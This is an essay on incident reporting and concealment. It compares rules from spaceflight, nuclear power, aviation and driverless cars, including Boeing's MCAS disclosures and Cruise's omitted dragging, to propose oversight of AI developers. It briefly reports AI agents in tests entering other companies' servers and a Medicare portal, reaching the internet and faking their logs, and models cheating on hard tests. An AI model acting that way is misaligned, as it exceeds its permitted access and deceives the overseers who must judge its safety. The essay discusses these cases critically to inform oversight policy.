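It is unclear whether Virgin Galactic concealed the event. The company said that FAA representatives were in its control room during the flight and at the debriefings afterwards, so some officials may have known what had happened. But air traffic controllers keep other aircraft away from a returning spacecraft, so they need to know at once if it leaves the area they are protecting. An official who sees it leave from the company's control room may assume that the company is telling the controllers.

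Nobody was hurt and the spacecraft was undamaged, so a rule based on harm would not have required a report. The FAA could still establish a violation because it had a record of where the spacecraft was supposed to be.

### Failures that a company predicts

Test flights often destroy hardware, either on purpose or as a risk the company knew about. The FAA allows for this with an exception for test-induced damage. Before the flight, the company tells the FAA what it is testing, the limits of the test, the outcomes it expects and the uncertainties it knows about. If the FAA agrees, damage within those limits does not count as a mishap. The exception does not apply if the test seriously injures someone, damages property unconnected with the launch or sends hazardous debris outside the agreed area.

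SpaceX used this exception for Starship's ninth test flight, in May 2025. Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9* lists the failures the FAA had approved in advance, including a hard water landing by the booster and the loss of the upper stage's heat shield or flaps during re-entry. The FAA still required an investigation into the loss of the upper stage, which had not completed its flight as planned.

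California's AI law also has an exclusion for tests, which covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. But a developer need not declare an evaluation's purpose in advance, so it can describe that purpose after seeing the result. The FAA's exception is harder to abuse. It also would not have exempted OpenAI from reporting in July 2026, because entering another company's servers is the closest AI equivalent to debris landing on a neighbour's property.

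### Who investigates and who permits the next flight

After a mishap, the FAA can investigate or authorise the company to do so under its supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, takes the lead if someone has died or been seriously injured, or if debris has damaged outside property in a way that could have killed someone.

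Companies almost always investigate their own mishaps. GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and mid-January 2023. None killed or seriously injured a member of the public. The NTSB led one investigation, into a mishap that killed a crew member, and the companies led the other 49. FAA officials said that the agency lacked the resources to investigate so many specialised designs, and that investigations would take 10 to 20 times longer if the agency did them itself. They also argued that a company knows its own rocket best.

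The FAA supervises these investigations. It expects regular updates and access to the company's meetings, records and data. It can also tell a company to investigate further. In one case, the company had found that a piece of hardware was not qualified for flight, and the FAA directed it to examine what the organisation could have done differently. Under the agency's guidance, investigators should look for organisational causes like these. If a loose fuel line starts a fire, for example, they should ask why the technician failed to secure it and why nobody checked the work.

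Some companies' mishap investigations were far from finding the root cause. GAO reviewed 40 reports that companies completed before a rule requiring them to investigate root causes took effect in 2021. In one, the company attributed a mishap to a structural failure without investigating how or why the structure had failed. FAA officials accepted that they should have checked the reports more carefully.

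The officials also told GAO that they had never seen a company try to hide a violation. That is weak evidence of honesty, because an agency that relies on companies for its information would be unlikely to hear about a hidden violation. GAO recommended that the FAA evaluate its process and set criteria for letting a company investigate its own mishap. The FAA completed the evaluation in 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation on criteria as open.

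The FAA's strongest power is its control over the next flight. A company must find and carry out measures to prevent a recurrence before it flies again, unless the FAA agrees otherwise. The FAA's *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* describes two ways to return to flight. The FAA can accept the company's final report, or it can allow flights while the investigation continues if the company shows that the risk to the public is acceptable. The FAA introduced the second option in 2020 after companies asked about it, and encourages companies to use it.

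This power gives a company a reason to find the cause quickly, since every week on the ground costs it money, but the next flight can still fail. After Starship's seventh test flight exploded in January 2025, SpaceX identified 11 corrective actions. Revill, in *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January ‘Mishap’ Investigations*, reports that the FAA verified SpaceX would implement them before the eighth flight, which also exploded, on 6 March.

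Some failures fall outside the system. In April 2019 a SpaceX vehicle exploded during a launchpad test. The FAA did not classify this as a mishap, because the vehicle had not yet been assigned to a flight and so the test was outside the company's licence. Lawyers have made a similar argument against applying the EU's AI Act to models not yet placed on the market.

The industry also has no formal system for sharing lessons. The FAA tried to set one up and failed, and was trying again at the time of GAO's audit. The NTSB publishes its investigation reports, but the FAA does not normally publish reports written by companies. Pilots have a better system, in which they report confidentially to NASA.

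### Telling passengers about the unknown

Companies must make a separate disclosure to people who pay to fly to space. Under the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements*, a company must describe in writing every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure them, before it takes their money or agrees to fly them. It must also tell them "that there are hazards that are not known" and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers must have a chance to ask questions and must consent in writing.

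The company must also disclose its own vehicle's safety record, including whether it took corrective action after past mishaps. The record covers only mishaps that killed or seriously injured someone, created a high risk of doing so, substantially damaged outside property, or dropped hazardous debris outside the planned area. The company may leave out a malfunction of a safety-critical system that had none of those results. Passengers may ask for more information about accidents and incidents, but they would have to know enough to do so.

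An AI developer could easily give its customers a similar warning about behaviour that nobody has predicted. But the warning works for spaceflight because passengers can choose not to fly. Hugging Face and the State Department had no such choice about OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

### How NASA's contracts reach companies

NASA's main rulebook for reporting and investigating mishaps and close calls is NPR 8621.1. It grades mishaps by severity from Type A, the most serious, to Type D. A close call is an event that causes little or no injury or damage but could have caused a mishap. NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) described a revision, then close to release, that would streamline the agency's resources for investigations.

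The requirements apply to private companies through a standard contract clause. According to a 2018 NASA notice, the clause requires contractors to tell the agency about any mishap from Type A to Type D and any close call. They must also send quarterly reports, which cover lost-time injuries and the cost of accidents (NASA, 2026). The agency wants this information partly to prevent the same events from happening again.

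NASA's contracts require suppliers to report near misses, without a new law for each industry it buys from. A government that buys AI services could add a similar clause to its contracts. The clause would cover only developers that wanted the government's business, but these would include several of the largest.

NASA, the FAA, the Air Force and the NTSB each define a mishap differently. The differences are large enough that the Air Force Safety Center published a guide to them, *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024). Most companies and officials told GAO that the differences caused no significant operational problems, though some thought common definitions would improve oversight.

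### Starliner and the choice of a label

Boeing built the Starliner capsule to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. Its first test flight, in December 2019, had no crew. The capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong time, used too much fuel and could not reach the station. While it was in orbit, engineers found another software error that could have made the service module hit the capsule after the two separated. They corrected it before the capsule returned to Earth.

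In March 2020 NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call", recognising that Boeing had nearly lost the capsule. The capsule had landed intact, so if NASA had counted only injuries and damage, it could have treated the flight as a disappointing test.

Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached the space station, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's movement. They docked after some of the thrusters recovered. NASA later decided not to bring the two astronauts home in Starliner, which returned to Earth empty in September. They came back in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

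NASA did not declare a mishap until February 2026, about 20 months after the event, when it reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap. NASA uses this category for fatal accidents, although large financial losses can also qualify. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions.

Boeing had not hidden Starliner's thruster failures from NASA, whose own controllers were following the flight. The delay was in classifying them. NASA had to judge whether the flight had gone badly enough to count as a mishap, but it also needed Starliner to succeed. A government that depends on a developer's models could face the same conflict, which is a good reason for someone other than the customer to classify serious AI incidents.

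### The objections before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning unless the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C). The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

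The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticised Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of passing them on. But it also found that a briefing in August 1985 had given senior officials at NASA headquarters enough detail about the damaged seals to require action before the next flight.

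Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier shuttle flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. If an anomaly is defined as a departure from what is expected, a fault that happens often enough stops counting as one. The same problem arises with AI models, which METR has observed routinely trying to cheat on its hardest tests. A developer that sees cheating every week may stop treating it as a warning, even when a model starts to cheat in a new and more dangerous way. Comparing events with a plan written in advance helps, provided the company cannot quietly loosen the plan whenever an event departs from it.

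The FAA's guidance now asks companies to record dissenting opinions in an investigation and to attach any minority report. That would preserve objections like those of Thiokol's engineers, but only after a mishap. The engineers needed a way to reach the decision-makers the night before the launch.

### What would work for AI

A launch is a single event with a planned path, so the rules can set a numerical limit on how far a rocket may stray from it. At each moment, the operator calculates where the vehicle would land if its engines stopped. In a normal flight, that point stays within a margin that allows for wind and for three standard deviations of variation in guidance and performance. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal flights would fall more than three standard deviations to either side. At the 2022 rate of 79 commercial launches a year, that would mean about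 one false alarm every five years.

The same margin would be useless for AI tests, even if a developer could reduce a model's behaviour to one number. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. Ordinary variation would put about 380 of them outside the margin, but a model had entered real systems in only six.

A rule about boundaries would make those six runs easier to single out. Before a hazardous test, a developer could tell the overseer which systems its agents may enter, whether they may use the internet and what damage the test might cause. If an agent went outside those limits, the developer would have to report it, whatever the agent's purpose and even if no one was harmed. The visa applications would qualify, since the test was supposed to use a practice copy of the form. So would the posts on the German wiki, if the test plan had not allowed agents to post there. Dangerous new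 abilities would still need a separate reporting rule.

A developer might not notice immediately that an agent had crossed the boundary, so a 24-hour deadline that ran from the event would often pass before the developer knew there was anything to report. A deadline that ran from when the developer reasonably believed a crossing had occurred would suit AI better, along with a duty to monitor hazardous tests in real time, as rocket companies must track their vehicles.

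The FAA's control over the next flight could have made more difference. OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, and it resumed cyber evaluations two days later. Under a rule like the FAA's, before resuming it would have had to identify the cause and put a fix in place, or persuade the overseer that another test was safe. The agents might then not have reached the internet on 8 July. This rule suits training runs and evaluations, which a company can stop and restart. It is much less suitable for a released model, which millions of people may be using with no natural pause between uses.

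For released models, the FAA's division between urgent and routine reports would be more useful. Developers could report serious departures from a model's published limits within a day or two, summarise less serious ones every few months and leave out the rest. They would first have to write those limits down in enough detail for someone else to check. Specifying everything a general-purpose model should and should not do is much harder than specifying a rocket's flight path.

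Spaceflight companies accept these duties because they cannot launch without a licence. AI developers often need no licence to train or test a model. Legislators could require developers to file test plans without creating a full licensing system. The overseer would need another way to enforce the rule, such as large fines or the power to suspend a type of test. It would also need enough staff to read the plans, since a developer may run many hazardous tests in the time it takes to prepare one launch.

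An AI overseer would probably have to let developers investigate many of their own incidents, for the same reasons the FAA does. The FAA had to deal with 50 mishaps in about 23 years, while Manifold Security's ledger lists 59 AI incidents in 15 months. But the overseer could insist on the access the FAA expects, including to company meetings, and on an account of organisational causes. An official supervising on those terms could have asked why OpenAI let testing continue in July, a question METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to ask.

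## Disclosure and concealment in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

American regulators can personally fine a nuclear executive who knows about a dangerous defect and doesn't report it. The AI laws in California and the EU fine the company instead. Boeing and the driverless-car company Cruise show how that approach has worked in other industries. Both admitted to withholding safety information from a federal agency, and no executive of either company went to prison for it.

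### Deadlines at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees American reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72) gives plant operators between one and eight hours to tell the NRC about an event.

| Deadline | Events (selected) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's technical limits under a rule that allows this in special circumstances |
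| 4 hours | The technical limits require a shutdown; the protection system trips a running reactor; the company plans a news release about a safety event or tells another government agency |
| 8 hours | The plant is seriously degraded; it is in a condition that nobody has analysed and that significantly reduces safety; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working |

Several of these triggers cover near misses. The operator must report a reactor trip during a test unless the trip was part of the planned sequence. The rule also covers events that the operator discovers up to three years after they happened.

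After the first call, the operator must keep the NRC informed while the event lasts and immediately pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This duty starts only once something else has triggered a report, so a puzzling reading alone does not qualify. But once the duty applies, the operator cannot wait for its engineers to explain a puzzling fact before reporting it. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that his company had learned much the same lesson.

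The NRC's four-hour reporting rule for news releases and notices to other agencies would be easy to copy. The NRC says it wants immediate reports either because it may have to act or because it needs accurate information when the public is worried. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal, Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it for another nine days. A rule like the NRC's would have required OpenAI to tell the overseer the same day it sent the email.

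### The officer's own duty

A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, also covers the firms that build nuclear plants and supply their safety parts. The regulation, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1977), defines a defect mainly as a departure from the purchase contract's technical requirements that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. A hazard is substantial only if it involves a major reduction in the protection of the public, which excludes most faulty parts.

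A company that finds such a departure has 60 days to evaluate it. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days, describing the problem and giving a date for completing the evaluation. If the evaluation confirms a defect, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report.

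If a company took the maximum time allowed at each step, the NRC might first hear of a defect about 69 days after discovery. OpenAI's 29 days between recording the Medicare break-in and emailing the agency would be well within that period. The regulation also requires companies to evaluate defects and inform officers "as soon as practicable", so they cannot simply wait until the deadlines. Still, these periods suit a faulty valve in a warehouse better than an agent that can break into another company within days.

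Part 21 defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, whereas California's SB 53 leaves open when discovery occurs. An inspector can check the date on a document. However, a company can delay the deadline by delaying the paperwork, so the definition works best in an industry that writes everything down. If staff at an AI developer discussed an alert in a chat and never wrote it up, the reporting period might not begin.

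Companies must also keep their evaluations for at least five years, including those that found no reportable defect, and let the NRC inspect them. A company that wrongly dismisses a problem therefore leaves evidence of its reasoning. AI developers could keep a similar file of events they decided not to report. This would cost little and let an overseer see whether a company was interpreting the reporting trigger too narrowly.

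A director, or an officer with authority over the work, such as the president or a vice-president, must notify the NRC. Officers may ask someone else to send the notice but remain responsible for it. They need not report a defect if they know that the NRC has already received written notice of it. The U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations* imposes a civil penalty on anyone subject to the duty who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice, and wilful violations of the regulation can be crimes.

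A personal penalty gives officers a reason to report even when silence would benefit the company. But officers cannot knowingly withhold information they never received, so the five-day internal deadline for informing them matters as much as the fine. OpenAI had no comparable legal deadline for passing on what one of its teams saw in May 2026. Part 21's outer limits would not have helped, however, because 60 days from late May ends after the attack on Hugging Face.

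Part 21 also provides other ways to report faults. Companies must post the rules where staff can see them, and the NRC takes calls from individuals at its own expense. A supplier that cannot judge whether a fault is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days. In AI, a similar duty could apply to outside testing firms such as Irregular.

### What Boeing told one half of the FAA

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of an existing airliner. Its new, larger engines made the nose pitch up in tight, high-speed turns, which passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

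Two groups at the FAA assessed the aircraft. One decided whether it met airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), whose facts Boeing accepted as true, describes what each group was told.

In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later lowered the bottom of that range to 0.2, which covered nearly all of an ordinary flight, including around take-off and landing. It told the airworthiness group about this change but did not tell the training group.

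Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course lasting a few hours, without sessions in a full-flight simulator, because this would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines. By Boeing's own assessment, avoiding simulator training saved it $243.6 million. In August 2016 the training group provisionally approved the computer course, assuming that the aircraft's systems would not change significantly.

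On 15 November 2016 a Boeing technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague in an internal chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

According to the agreement, the pilots had until then been passing on outdated information without realising it, and the deception began when they failed to correct it. A week after the chat, Boeing proposed deleting MCAS from the training group's draft report, on the grounds that the system worked outside normal flight. One of the pilots repeated the request in January 2017. The final report, published that July, did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials for American airlines.

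A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training group learned only afterwards how widely MCAS could operate. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later. The 2021 agreement says MCAS activated on both flights and may have played a role in the crashes. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit went further in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributing the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS.

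Boeing told officials at the FAA, but not the ones deciding on training, and apparently nobody passed the information on to them. AI developers already deal with several agencies, and SB 53 seems to prevent California from giving the federal government some of what they submit. A developer could fully disclose a fact to one office while another office made a decision without knowing it.

### How the criminal case ended

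The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by interfering with the training group's work. The department agreed to defer the prosecution for three years in return for $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the families of the dead. The airlines' share could include money Boeing had already paid them. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

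The penalty equalled what Boeing had saved on simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain is a poor deterrent unless the company is sure of being caught. Boeing received no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not come forward in time, and only partial credit for cooperating because it had frustrated investigators for the first six months.

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, but the judge rejected it that December, according to the chronology in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

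Prosecutors and Boeing agreed a different deal in May 2025. The Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) required Boeing to pay a further penalty of $243.6 million, which brought the total to the legal maximum of $487.2 million. Boeing also had to provide $444.5 million for the families and invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant.

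Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. FlightGlobal quotes him as agreeing with the victims' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the appeal in March 2026. It found that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights, and said it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

Boeing therefore paid heavily, but neither the company nor any of its employees was ever convicted. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* records that a jury acquitted Mark Forkner of all charges in March 2022. Flying reports that he was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges and that the jury saw too little evidence that he meant to deceive. One juror blamed a failure of communication by the company and the regulator.

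The acquittal is in tension with Boeing's admission that two of its pilots deliberately deceived the FAA. A company can agree to such an admission to end a case, while prosecutors must prove an individual's intent beyond reasonable doubt. Part 21 presents a related difficulty, because the NRC must show that an officer knew. But a civil penalty normally requires less proof than a conviction, and the duty belongs to a senior officer rather than to whichever employee dealt with the regulator.

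When the 2025 agreement ends, Boeing's chief executive and finance chief must certify that the company has met its disclosure obligations, and federal law on false statements applies to the certification. An AI law could require a named executive to certify each year that the developer has reported every event it had to report.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

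The human driver caused the first collision, but the automated car caused the dragging, which was what regulators most needed to know about. Cruise's car was programmed to travel up to 100 feet when pulling over. It stopped sooner only because the software detected a mismatch in wheel speeds.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. According to Cruise, the lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. The company submitted their report to a state regulator (Cruise 2024). Luu's detailed notes on the report give an hour-by-hour account.

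At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted in an internal channel that the car had moved after the collision. More than 100 people discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00. At 9:05, before the briefings began, staff discussed it again while preparing for the one with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

| Time on 3 October | Audience | What Cruise showed | When the full video arrived |
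|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transport adviser | Full video, reportedly with connection problems | – |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Video that failed to play the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| 11:30 a.m. | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | Full video, by Cruise's account, with connection problems | 13 October (DMV) |
| 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing, on a phone call; Cruise staff say the commission declined the video | 19 October |
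| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times, without problems | – |

Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to any of these officials. They planned to let the "video speak for itself" (Fortune, 2024) and expected the officials to ask about anything that needed explaining. But the footage had frozen, so the officials could not ask about what it would have shown. The company's leaders were also preoccupied with press reports that blamed their car for the collision, so they emphasised the human driver's part in it.

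Cruise sent NHTSA a written report that afternoon. The form required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had received the full video about an hour earlier, but without an explanation of what to look for. An updated report, due after ten days, also left out the dragging. According to Luu's notes, a paralegal filed it, and nobody had told them to add the missing facts. Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report on 2 November.

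By then the public knew about the dragging. City officials had noticed it at the 3:30 meeting and asked about it. Forbes asked Cruise for comment on 5 October, but the company declined and stood by its original press release. Forbes published the story the next day, citing a local politician. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

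Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise intended to deceive regulators in the briefings of 3 October. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. These findings are unflattering enough that the report does not read like a whitewash. But Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

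In a November 2024 settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The admission concerned the written report, so it does not strictly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, which concerned the spoken briefings.

Luu thinks the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most would have been. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, AI developers, which have largely grown out of the same industry, may not know what a safety regulator needs unless it tells them.

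### The price of the omission

| Authority | Sanction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 | The cars' safety, and misrepresenting safety information |
| Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 in a 2024 settlement | Incomplete information and misleading public comments |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million in September 2024 | Not fully reporting the crash |
| Justice Department | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024 | The false record |

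Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reported the NHTSA fine. The three payments, all for what Cruise failed to disclose, total about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the effect General Motors reported in its accounts. Losing the permit and halting operations mattered far more than the fines.

It is hard to tell how much Cruise's silence contributed to the suspension of its permit. The DMV might have suspended the permit even if Cruise had described the dragging at once, since a car that drags a pedestrian is a safety problem whether or not its maker discloses it. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound" and a direct result of how Cruise had treated its regulators.

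Prosecutors counted it in Cruise's favour that the company had investigated, that it had decided to publish the findings, and that the employees it identified as responsible had lost their jobs. This leniency rewards candour after the event, which helps investigators but comes too late for an agency deciding whether the cars should stay on the road.

### The federal crash-reporting order

A standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 required Cruise to report the collision. The order applies to manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles, and it covers a crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The duty to report does not depend on fault, so it applied even though a human driver had caused the first collision.

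In 2023, NHTSA's crash-reporting order required companies to report a serious crash within one day and update the report after ten. An amendment relaxed the order from June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes monthly.

A longer deadline gives a company time to get the facts right, but Cruise already knew about the dragging. More than 100 of its people had learned of it hours before the company filed its one-day report. Under a five-day deadline, Cruise could have waited until 7 October to report anything in writing, and by then Forbes had already published the story.

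AI law has no reporting trigger as clear as a crash. A company can usually tell whether one of its cars has hit something, but OpenAI and California could disagree in good faith about whether the agents' conduct in July 2026 met the definition in SB 53. The nearest equivalent to a crash is probably an unauthorised entry into someone else's system, because a developer can establish that it happened without first deciding why the model did it or how dangerous it was.

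### Proving that a company kept quiet

Boeing's and Cruise's silence could be proved because each company had a dated internal message showing what its staff knew and later sent the regulator a document that omitted it. Boeing's edit deleting MCAS came a week after the chat about the simulator, and Cruise's one-day report came about 11 hours after the engineer's message.

These cases cannot show how often concealment works, because companies that conceal something successfully never appear in such comparisons. Boeing's and Cruise's omissions could easily have stayed hidden for longer. Boeing's surfaced after a crash that killed 189 people, and Cruise's surfaced partly because the video connection worked at one meeting.

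AI developers keep plenty of internal messages, but leaving a fact out makes a report false only if the report had to include it. NHTSA's form required an account of what happened after the crash. SB 53 requires only a brief statement, so a developer could truthfully report that its agents had entered another company's servers without mentioning that the agents had faked their logs. The table compares some features of the older rules with AI law.

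| Feature | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Personal penalty for an officer who knowingly fails to report (nuclear) | No | No |
| Set questions about the course of the event (driverless cars) | Very few | Yes |
| Duty to update the first report (nuclear, driverless cars) | Optional | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Notice to the overseer when the company tells another agency (nuclear) | No | No |

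The duty to update earlier statements gets too little attention. Boeing's pilots began with an honest mistake, and Cruise's staff say they did not know about the dragging when they issued their first press release. In each case the offence was failing to correct the record. Under SB 53, a developer need not correct a report that it later learns was wrong.

Prosecutors charged both companies with deceiving an agency, and did not have to prove that the deception had hurt anyone. The same federal laws apply to AI developers when they deal with the government. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These laws work well against a company that has to report, or chooses to, and then leaves out the worst part.

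Laws against false reports are much weaker against a company that has no duty to report and says nothing. If Cruise had not been required to describe the crash, federal prosecutors would have had no false report to charge it with. Most of the AI incidents of 2026 arguably fell outside any American reporting duty. A developer could therefore have been prosecuted for giving a federal agency a half-true report, but would probably have broken no law by saying nothing.

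## Whether concealment by one party can be justified

Concealment means knowingly withholding information from the overseer that is relevant to its task. A developer can do this lawfully wherever the reporting rules have gaps, but it may still be wrong. There are often good reasons to keep an incident out of the newspapers, but most of them are weak reasons for keeping it from the overseer, and almost none justifies misleading the overseer.

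### Four ways to withhold

A developer can conceal an event from the public, the people affected or the overseer, or it can mislead the overseer about it. An argument for one of these may not support the others. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, publishing the weakness before it was fixed would have helped other intruders. That was a sound reason not to tell the public, but not a reason to delay telling Services Australia, which could fix the portal, or the officials in Canberra who deal with AI and cybersecurity. If OpenAI's email had falsely denied that the agent read any files, the agency might have closed the matter without investigating.

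Philosophers disagree about how far silence differs from lying. In *Secrets* (1982), Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon argues that keeping a secret may need one too, though a weaker one than a lie needs. He places both on a scale that runs from candour through reticence and secrecy to deception and lying. Being informative, which means giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more, is near the candid end.

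How much a developer should disclose depends on who is asking. Telling a journalist that its agents entered another company's servers, but not that the agents had faked their logs, is ordinary secrecy. Leaving the same fact out of a report to an official who must decide whether testing can resume is much worse, because the official needs it for that decision and will probably assume the report is complete. Mahon also notes that people can hide a relevant detail by giving many irrelevant ones. Cruise came close to this when it dwelt on the human driver's part in the collision.

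### A duty beyond the law

People exposed to a risk have a claim to have it judged by someone who does not profit from it. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's hacking tests, and OpenAI never asked whether Hugging Face would accept the danger. When only the developer knows about a risk, it decides how much danger other people must bear while it keeps the revenue.

An overseer also cannot do its job without the facts, just as the officials who launched Challenger could not weigh objections they had never heard. Concealment from the overseer is therefore worse than most other secrecy. An informed overseer can order a developer to publish what it wrongly kept from the public, but if the developer hides the same thing from the overseer, there may be nobody to correct the mistake.

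A developer that decides alone whether to report is judging its own case. Even honest staff who have spent a year on a model and want to release it will tend to find innocent explanations of a strange result more convincing. The developer usually understands the model better than any official does, which is a reason to let it investigate and argue its view, but not to let it decide in private that there is nothing to investigate.

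A company might object that legislators decided what it must report, and that it did what society asked. This objection has some force, since a company cannot report everything. But legislators could not foresee every kind of unexpected behaviour, and California narrowed its definition of a reportable incident partly to satisfy the bill's opponents. A company that lobbied for a gap in the law cannot fairly present that gap as society's judgment that the unreported information does not matter.

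### Whether the developer could defend the secret in public

Bok did not think secrecy was bad in itself. She wrote that "secret practices protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews), and argued that people need some control over secrecy to protect their identity, plans, actions and property (Lee 2011, *Bok*). A company also has plans and property to protect, but its claim to keep secrets is weaker than a person's because it does not need privacy to stay sane or free, as Bok thought human beings do.

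Under her test of public justification, someone who keeps a secret should be able to defend the practice openly to reasonable people, including those it harms. Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) examines Kant's test in detail.

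Both tests require the rule to be public but allow the secret itself to stay hidden. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can openly defend a rule that allows surprise raids. American agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, because doing so would reveal what it contains. The encyclopedia suggests that this practice can pass Kant's test if the public has debated the permissible grounds for refusal and there are procedures for checking them.

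A developer could publicly defend a rule that lets it withhold the details of an unfixed weakness from the public, provided it gives them to the overseer and to whoever can fix the weakness. Most people at risk would probably accept that rule. The developer would struggle to defend a rule that lets it withhold from the overseer anything it thinks the overseer might misunderstand, because the people at risk would point out that the developer alone decides what counts as a misunderstanding.

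A rule can pass Kant's test and still be unjust. A sufficiently powerful actor can announce an unjust rule and suffer no consequences, so a dominant developer could openly declare that it will tell nobody anything. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought an act could fail the test and still be right, because some acts are right only if they stay secret. He thought people who believed this should keep the belief fairly secret too. A developer could similarly reason that one lie to a regulator would prevent a disaster, even though a public rule permitting such lies would be harmful. This reasoning is consistent, but a developer that had misjudged the situation could reason the same way, and outsiders could not tell whether a developer had judged correctly.

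### What engineers owe the public

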